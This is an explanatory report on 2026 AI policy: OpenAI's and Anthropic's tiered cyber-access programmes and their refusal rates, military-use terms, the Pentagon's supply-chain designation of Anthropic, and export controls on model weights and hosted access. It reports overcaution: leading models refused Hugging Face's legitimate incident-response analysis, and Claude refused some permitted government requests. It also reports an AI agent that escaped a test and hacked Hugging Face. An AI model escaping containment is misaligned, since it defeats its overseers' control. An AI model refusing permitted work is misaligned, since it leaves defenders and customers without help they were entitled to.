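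In August OpenAI split the programme into Daybreak Blue and Red and added GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red. To measure the difference, it tested how often its models would respond to requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber responded to 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95.0%.

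The gain under Blue was tiny because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still made it refuse after Blue removed the safeguards around it. OpenAI had to train another model to answer the advanced requests in the test. The test covered only those requests, so it does not show how much Blue helped with everyday work such as malware analysis.

One of OpenAI's examples from August shows how far the permitted activities had expanded. The user asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password protection and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies, but doesn't state a purpose or say who owns the computer. Criminals can use such cookies to get into an account without its password. A red team might need the same program to show a client what a thief could take. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it, and the other models refused.

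OpenAI also expanded the range of downstream customers that month. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cisco, that can use the models in their security products and in work for clients. The partner programme had been part of Daybreak since the launch in June, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Access stays with the partner, which agrees the limits of each job with its client. A company that never applied to OpenAI can therefore have a partner attack its systems with GPT-5.6-Cyber and receive the findings. The announcement mentions identity checks as a possible safeguard but does not say whether OpenAI vets the clients.

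GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, at first for only some Red customers, and this time the capability grew too. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reporting by CyberScoop, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This makes the permission test part of the model's training, where before it rested mostly on the customer's promise, but the model still relies on the user to describe the scope truthfully.

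### "Defensive" and "offensive" on OpenAI's help page

On 3 June 2026, OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* said that approved customers could use GPT-5.5 for "eligible defensive cybersecurity workflows". By 17 June, OpenAI had dropped "defensive" from that sentence and divided customers' work into three categories: writing secure software, defensive operations, and "authorized offensive testing".

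OpenAI edited the English text between the two dates, so the difference is not the result of a slow translation. The copy from 3 June has a Hungarian menu, but a notice at the top says that no Hungarian version exists yet and that the page is shown in English. Both copies also carry a label saying that OpenAI had updated the page six hours earlier.

The edit changed less than the new heading suggests. On 3 June the list of permitted work already included penetration testing, red teaming and ways of evading detection, and the page already mentioned workflows that "require offensive cyber capabilities". The clearest addition was exploit development, which the earlier list did not name. Both versions open by limiting the programme to "authorized defensive cybersecurity work", so after the edit OpenAI classed offensive testing as part of defensive work.

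By 30 November, the word "offensive" was again absent from OpenAI's description of Red, which now said it was for "advanced, authorized security assessments" and vulnerability research. The rules had not become stricter, since Red customers could by then use models that refused far less than those available in June. The description is a poor guide to what the models will do, and OpenAI's published examples and refusal rates are a better one.

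### Anthropic's programmes, April to December

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it gave few users access to Mythos Preview but already expected them to use it for a wide range of activities, including penetration testing and finding flaws in their own code. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, and counted penetration testing among the model's "defensive tasks". Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, citing the Financial Times, reports that those with access included the EU's cybersecurity agency and a military alliance, NATO.

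Everyone else had the single-tier Cyber Verification Program. Helton recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude blocked his security research and that Anthropic approved him for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days after he registered. In early September, Anthropic told another customer in *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) that the approval covered basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work. Ordinary customers could thus do offensive work with Claude well before Anthropic created the Red Team Access tier.

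In August Anthropic made its strongest model, Mythos 5, available to many more people through products that return only finished results. Enterprise customers could use it to scan their code through Claude Security, and Anthropic began working with security companies to build it into their products. The scanner reports each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. The engineer from the earlier example would get her patch this way, but she wouldn't get an exploit to test it with.

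October's three tiers widened the category of defensive use to include more users of Mythos, among them independent researchers, and more activities, up to authorised attacks on critical infrastructure. By early December, constrained products had extended it to downstream customers.

Anthropic also changed its list of forbidden work. In July, the examples were two techniques, mass data theft and ransomware. By December, they were mostly harmful results, such as extortion, physical damage and election interference. Neither list is complete, so Anthropic may still forbid data theft even though the later list omits it. A ban on results leaves approved users more techniques than a ban on techniques does, but it is harder to apply because the same tool can lead to a test report or to extortion.

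### Steps in the other direction

Some changes narrowed access. A few days before OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, it paused work on its next model, Astra. It could not rule out that Astra could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. At the same time, OpenAI was loosening the safeguards on a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) contrasts Astra with this model, which stayed below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

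Blue customers and individuals also have less access than before. In August, OpenAI still relaxed the safeguards on its most advanced public model, then GPT-5.6 Sol, for Blue customers, and it offered Red as well as Blue to individuals. By late November, it had stopped doing either.

OpenAI added account security requirements as it reduced its models' refusals. From June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on stronger login protection. From September, every individual in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a small device used to confirm who is logging in.

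Anthropic's reach shrank for a different reason, a US government order in June 2026 that took Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic at first restored the model only to a set of US organisations.

### Does the label still limit anything?

The developers argue that defenders are short of time. In June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would need the best security tools. OpenAI also appeals to fairness, saying in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, one of its security researchers, told reporters that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity.

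Letting defenders write exploits also has a practical benefit, because a working exploit shows which flaws matter. Models now report more flaws than people can fix, and Axios noted in April that, according to some experts, many of these are neither new nor easy to exploit. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of its protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. Exploit work can therefore lead to repairs, but OpenAI's own researchers did it in this case, so the example is weak evidence of how outside customers behave.

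A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed how a narrow definition of defensive use can hinder defenders. In July an AI agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped from a test and hacked the company. CNA reported that when Hugging Face asked leading American models to analyse data from the attack, they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. The work was incident response and did not require writing an exploit. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

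One argument against the label "defensive use" is that companies whose main work is offensive now qualify. Escape, a security company that Anthropic admitted to its programme, says of building offensive tools: "It's the whole platform." In October Anthropic wrote that its programme "is built for defense" and that organisations whose main business fell outside that scope might not be eligible. By December it described Red Team Access as meant for firms and teams "whose core work is offensive". Both statements can be true if attacking a consenting client counts as defence, but under that definition hardly any technique is too offensive for an approved user.

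The argument is right about techniques but weaker about people and targets. Red customers still may not attack a system without permission, and most of the public cannot become Red customers. Some security researchers find the limits too tight and told TechCrunch that Blue leaves them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models stripped of their safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. In practice, "defensive" has come to mean roughly "authorised". That is a real limit, but a developer can enforce it only if it can find out what the system's owner agreed to, and a request for an exploit seldom includes that information.

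## Military use and the "non-lethal" category

Developers have judged military uses of AI models by the harm they cause. The owner's permission, which decides most cases in computer security, doesn't work as a test here because an enemy doesn't consent to military action. Several developers barred weapons and combat uses but allowed, either from the start or later, uses that injure nobody directly, such as translation, maintenance and medical planning. These are usually called non-lethal uses.

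The "non-lethal" category suits objects fairly well, since a stretcher is non-lethal whoever carries it. It suits general-purpose models less well because they have no fixed function, and a cook and a targeting officer can use the same copy on the same day.

### From a translation to a target

Suppose an American army unit abroad picks up a radio call in a language nobody there speaks. A soldier asks a model to translate it and learns that forty fuel trucks will cross a river before dawn. An analyst asks the model for a one-page summary of the translation and some drone reports. A logistics officer asks it which roads can carry loaded tankers, when the convoy will reach the bridge, and which of the unit's aircraft have enough fuel to get there. A targeting officer then asks it to rank the trucks and the bridge by how much their loss would hurt the enemy.

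The first three requests are office work, and a relief agency could make them too, to keep its own trucks away from the fighting. But they supply everything needed for the fourth. Mistakes also carry over. If the model mistranslates the name of the bridge, in the step that looked most harmless, the aircraft may attack the wrong one.

A drone with a model on board could go one step further by picking out the trucks and attacking them without anyone approving the strike. This is what the developers and the Pentagon mean by lethal autonomous warfare.

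A developer can refuse all military customers, which blocks even the translation. It can ban weapons work, which probably blocks the ranking, though the model only produces a list. Or it can ban only the autonomous attack. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both moved most of the way from the first position to the last.

### How the developers admitted military customers

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate prohibited uses. The second would have barred even the translation. OpenAI dropped the "military and warfare" ban that day but kept a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons. The company said some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on securing open-source software.

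In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on defences against drones. Its models would help operators detect, assess and respond to incoming drones in time. OpenAI presented this as protection for American personnel. Software that determines whether an approaching aircraft is hostile is part of how a weapon is aimed, and some aircraft carry people, so the work is not clearly non-lethal even though its intended targets are machines.

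OpenAI's general policy at the start of 2026 barred "weapons development, procurement, or use". It also barred national security and intelligence work without OpenAI's "review and approval", so a military customer needed a separate agreement.

The licence for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Anduril, and it later extended the exception to allied countries. One of Meta's examples was Oracle's use of Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. This work is clerical, but some of the aircraft it helps maintain carry bombs. Meta referred to responsible and ethical uses but did not list any uses that remained forbidden to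 the approved agencies.

The ban remained for everyone else, but Meta can't enforce it against an army that has downloaded the weights. Days before Meta announced the exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model.

Google had made the best-known promise in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. It pledged not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. That wording fits a missile guidance system better than a general model, whose principal purpose is not injury. Reasonable people could disagree about whether ranking the trucks "directly" facilitates injury.

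Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but lists no uses it will refuse. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, argued then that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

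From June 2024, Anthropic made a narrow exception that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but its bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking still applied. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a partisan but detailed account of the later appeal ruling, also lists weapons development among the permitted uses.

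By then "non-lethal" no longer described Anthropic's limits. Its terms allowed a person to choose a target with Claude's help and then bomb it, but still prohibited mass surveillance, which is non-lethal.

### Two exclusions and "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. The two sides came into conflict that autumn while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

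Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the weapons ban by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and that a mistake could be grave. His main argument for the surveillance ban was that, in Anthropic's view, lawmakers had not written the law with AI in mind. An agency may lawfully buy phone location records, and a model can read them all even if the agency lacks the staff to do so. Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

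Pentagon officials replied that neither use was permitted anyway, since humans stay involved in lethal decisions and the military does not conduct domestic surveillance, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*. If that is right, the two bans would have restricted the Pentagon very little in practice. Its real objection was to a supplier having any say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said likewise that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

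One of two episodes that made the Pentagon more suspicious was a meeting in December 2025. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

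The second episode followed an operation that RedState identifies, from media reports Anthropic gave the court, as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in the operation, and Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere. The records do not show whether the executive was asking about ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

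Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and in early March he designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes, which lets the Pentagon exclude its products from military systems and from contractors' work on them. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's Claude models still supported US operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

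### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations separately, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond first. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

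The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was handling the case under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and had already refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that judges should be slow to manage how the military obtains AI during a war when the harm on the other side was financial and limited to one company.

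On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute covers "any person", not just an adversary, who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implied malice, as "sabotage" does. Judge Gregory Katsas disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic deliberately changes how Claude functions by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState quotes him as accepting that the company does this "with noble intentions", but under his reading its intentions did not matter.

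The majority also had evidence of refusals. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Claude had turned down some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. In the fuel convoy case, Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, but a model trained to avoid violent material could still have refused to translate the call. A customer can therefore lose a permitted use because of the model's training. Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to prevent such refusals, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the company later resolved the ones the court cited.

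Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. Her objection has force because, if training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, every developer with safeguards manipulates its product, and the Pentagon may choose which of them to exclude. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

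The rulings conflict partly because they apply different statutes, but on free speech the courts looked at the same events and disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin concluded that he wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority in Washington concluded that he was responding to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term he considered essential. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

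The Pentagon's best argument is about planning. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who builds a plan around Claude needs to know that it will work when the plan is carried out. That is a good reason to buy something else, but a weaker reason for a formal finding that the company endangers national security. Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the hearing in May, saying the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

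The designation keeps Claude out of the products that contractors deliver to the Pentagon, which refusing to buy Claude would not have done. Under certain contract clauses, a supplier may have to find out where it uses Claude in government work, report this, and stop using Claude there if the Pentagon tells it to. Whether this duty covers a contractor's ordinary office work depends on the case.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026,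 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which seems to conflict with both courts' accounts of what Anthropic had agreed to allow. He may have meant older terms or those for ordinary customers. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said only that it was not using the model for "war activities" or its supply chain.

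The Pentagon may not need to win such arguments in future. In the summer of 2026 the government was proposing standard contract terms that would let it freely use any AI tool it buys, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the compromise Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI says its agreement protects Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

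The contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to conditions. OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes Department policy, so it partly controls when this restriction applies. Its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban such weapons. Anthropic's exclusion would have applied regardless of Pentagon policy.

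OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, so a later policy change could not loosen them. The published wording only partly supports this, because it dates the directive but not the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control.

The first version of the surveillance terms ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources. The addition addresses Anthropic's concern about data that an agency can lawfully buy. Because it covers only intentional surveillance, it does not clearly address Anthropic's other concern, that a model might gather more on Americans than anyone intended.

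OpenAI relies less on contract wording than Anthropic did, and more on keeping the model in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement does not allow. This seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing when a model in a data centre writes a target list that another machine acts on. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

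The convoy shows how the two sets of terms differ in practice.

| Request | OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Anthropic's terms at the end of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Translate and summarise the radio call | Allowed for an army unit; an intelligence agency such as the NSA needs a new agreement | Allowed |
| Work out the convoy's route and which aircraft can reach it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rank the trucks for an officer, who decides | Allowed | Allowed |
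| Let a drone choose and attack trucks by itself | Barred where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Barred |
| Search Americans' calls in bulk in the same way | Barred if intentional | Barred |

Neither developer's rules stop the convoy task before the attack. OpenAI's rules come closest to stopping it at the first step, where the obstacle is which agency is asking. Llama's licence would stop an army at that step unless Meta had given it an exception. Google's principles do not specify where the task would have to stop.

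The comparison also weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" but kept more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever had, and the Pentagon accepted that risk. This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about the agreement than about the technology.

### Caution toward military and police customers

Anthropic's October 2026 rules for security firms treated military work differently. They were cautious toward firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The only risk Anthropic cited in explaining this caution was that the model's abilities would spread or be used for other purposes, and it did not mention killing.

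A company that breaks into locked phones for police forces may have a warrant for every phone and still fail on this ground, because the method it develops with Claude works equally well on a journalist's phone, and the police may share the method. A hospital's security team that finds the same flaw has an interest in getting it fixed, while an intelligence agency may prefer to keep it secret and unfixed.

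The rule depended on how much of a firm's business came from such customers, but Anthropic did not give a threshold or say what extra evidence would satisfy it. The rule also seemed inconsistent with the company's close work with the US government, whose National Security Agency, an intelligence service, reportedly began using Mythos in April. Anthropic seems to trust a government customer it has negotiated with directly more than a private firm acting as an intermediary for a government.

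### Japan's five categories

In April 2014, Japan replaced a near-total ban on arms exports with rules that allowed certain sales. Companies could generally export finished military equipment only for the non-lethal purposes of rescue, transport, warning, surveillance or minesweeping. This limit did not apply to equipment that Japan had developed jointly with another country.

The list was too narrow in some places and too broad in others. Japan had to amend its guidelines in March 2022 before it could send bulletproof vests and helmets to Ukraine, because body armour fitted none of the five purposes. Air-surveillance radars did fit, and a Japanese company sold some to the Philippines in 2020. A radar does not hurt anyone itself, but a missile battery can use its data to aim, much as the pilots use the translated radio call to find the trucks.

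The government then loosened the rules through exceptions. In December 2023 it allowed companies that build weapons under foreign licence to export them to the country that granted the licence, which made it possible to export Patriot missiles to the United States. In March 2024 it agreed to let other countries buy the fighter jet that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy. In April 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet abolished the five categories. Japan can now export lethal weapons after the government reviews the sale, in principle to countries that have signed a defence equipment agreement with it.

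Over about two years, the AI developers also started with rules based on purpose, made exceptions for favoured customers, and ended up relying mostly on who the customer is. In both cases, the list was set aside when the government wanted something it excluded. Awkward cases like the radar had already shown that the categories did not separate harmless equipment from the rest.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because a customer can change what an AI model does by typing a new request. A model that a developer approves for translation can also rank targets. Japanese officials could inspect a minesweeper before it left port and be sure that its function would be the same on arrival. They could also require the buyer to ask permission before reselling it.

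## When model access or fine-tuning help counts as an export

Export law developed around physical goods such as minesweepers. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, only text crosses the border, so lawyers disagree about whether the developer has exported anything.

### Five questions

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use exports through the Export Administration Regulations. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department has separate rules for weapons. An exporter can work through Commerce's regulations as five questions:

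1. Is the thing controlled? The regulations cover commodities, software and "technology", meaning information for developing, producing or using an item. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Most American products are not on the list and can go to most countries without a licence.
2. Did anyone export it? Sending an item abroad is an export, whether by ship or by email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts. This is a deemed export, because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country.
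3. Who gets it? The strictest rules apply to the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. BIS often adds Macau, and it often looks at where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
4. What will they use it for? An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on the use or the user. It can apply to an item that is not on the list.
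5. Does an exception apply? Information and software that anyone can freely obtain are outside the regulations, with a few exclusions. Licence exceptions allow some exports of listed items without an application.

The first question does not mention services, and most of the legal disputes about AI come from that omission. BIS regulates things and information, not services such as running a computer for somebody else.

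### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Existing export law applies most clearly to model weights. A developer that sends a weights file to a server abroad has exported it. Giving the file to a foreign engineer in California is probably a deemed export, because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, weights and the model's design together make up the whole working model. However, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that machines run, and someone could argue that weights resemble it. The one time BIS listed weights, it treated them as technology instead, giving them a code from the technology series.

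That listing was in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability. The threshold was about double the amount used to train the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model exceeded it.

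A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The outcome depended on the recipient's tier, and the rule used the same tiers for chips.

| Tier | Countries | Weights of controlled models | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 partners, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence needed for companies based there, if they stored the weights securely | No licence needed for companies based and located there, with a certificate |
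| 2 | Most of the world | Licence normally refused | Licence normally granted until the country used up its quota, worth about 50,000 high-end chips |
| 3 | Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

Whether a company could receive model weights depended more on where it was headquartered than on where it would receive them. For example, a German carmaker's plant in Brazil could have received them, while a Brazilian carmaker next door would normally have been refused.

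The rule exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model. As open models improved, the effective threshold for closed models would have risen above 10^26. The exemption for closed models makes sense, because withholding one achieves little if an equally good model is free to download.

A controlled closed model remained controlled after fine-tuning. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) includes a note, written for models made abroad, that the control entry still covered weights after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the numbers less precisely to save memory).

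The rule was more generous to closed models built on open ones. The developer needed a licence only if its extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the model's total training. Suppose a company took an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and privately trained it with *x* more. The result was controlled if *x* was more than a quarter of (2 × 10^26 + *x*), which means more than about 6.7 × 10^25. The fixed figure hardly mattered, since a quarter of any total above 10^26 is more than 2.5 × 10^25.

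Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that computing. A company could have turned an open model into a tool for planning air strikes without coming near the threshold, because the test measured only the amount of training, not its purpose. Other rules on military use would have had to cover that case.

BIS also extended US law to weights trained in foreign data centres on listed American chips. A customer based outside Tier 1 who wanted help training a controlled model became a new "red flag", or warning sign, for cloud companies. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and then apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

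These controls did not restrict use over an API, so a customer in Tier 2 could have kept sending prompts to a model whose weights it could not receive.

Companies and allied governments objected to the rule, and on 12 May 2025, three days before most duties began, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it (Wiley Rein, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance*, 2025). BIS called this a rescission but left the text in the regulations. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. In July 2026 the National Law Review warned that officials could revive the control on weights without notice. BIS deleted the control on 19 November 2026.

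Since then, BIS has had no list entry specifically for model weights. A developer can usually send weights to a company in a friendly country without a licence, but embargoes and end-use controls still apply. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. It can also attach conditions to hardware. Under a January 2026 rule, cloud companies in China that receive certain Nvidia chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

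### Remote access and the three advisory opinions

BIS considered ordinary cloud software long before chatbots, in three opinions on which the industry still relies.

The first, BIS (2009), is a reply to a question about companies that let customers store data or run programs on rented computers. BIS concluded that the regulations didn't cover the service because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the customer uses the rented computers to send a controlled design abroad, the customer is the exporter. But the provider is still responsible for what it knows, and sending the customer controlled software to install is an export by the provider.

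In January 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud company would be responsible for a deemed export if foreign technicians it employs saw a customer's controlled files. Burns (2013), in a talk to research universities, said BIS thought it would not, again because the cloud company is not the exporter. He added that the discussion had left out the customer, who might be the exporter.

The third opinion, BIS (2014), concerned online stores where people use a program in the cloud without downloading it. DeButts (2014) wrote that it completed the guidance from the first two, and that American companies could now offer software to foreign users this way without an export licence.

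These opinions settle the matter if a hosted model is just another program in the cloud. Whether it is depends partly on what counts as a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology, and that merely being able to access technology does not release it. Someone who chats with a model learns almost nothing about its weights, so ordinary users seem to receive no controlled technology even if the weights are controlled.

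Commerce would probably reply that users can distill a hosted model by training another model on its answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back to the source code with much effort. It argues that access to a hosted model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

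The comparison is persuasive for a person with a few questions, but less so for a laboratory that uses thousands of accounts to collect training data, because the laboratory gains part of what the model can do. It still does not have the weights, though, and the regulations contain no obvious word for copying a model's abilities without them. In June 2026 Commerce nevertheless treated access to Anthropic's models as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel and notes that the three cloud opinions were still on BIS's website.

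Sanctions law reaches further than Commerce's export regulations because the Treasury Department can forbid services as well as exports. Its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. A developer could therefore comply with Commerce's regulations and still violate sanctions by serving a customer. But Congress has barred Treasury from controlling "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

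### Why the Remote Access Security Act implies a gap

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department the power it lacks to control remote access. The U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports and re-exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to find that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

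The definition covers any item under the statute, so it could reach models as well as chips. The bill would not itself require anyone to get a licence. Commerce would have to write the rules and keep Congress informed about them.

The bill is useful evidence of how officials understood their power, but it can't decide a court case alone. BIS had pressed for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and Commerce would hardly need it if it already had this power. The government can answer that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt, and courts are wary of reading much into a bill that never passed.

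The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still in committee in August and had not become law by 18 November. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

Some of the same ideas may pass in the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties want to add chip controls to it. One of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The ban would not change access to models.

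### When an answer is itself controlled

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer could be controlled "technology" even if the model is not, if the answer contains information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user receives the answer.

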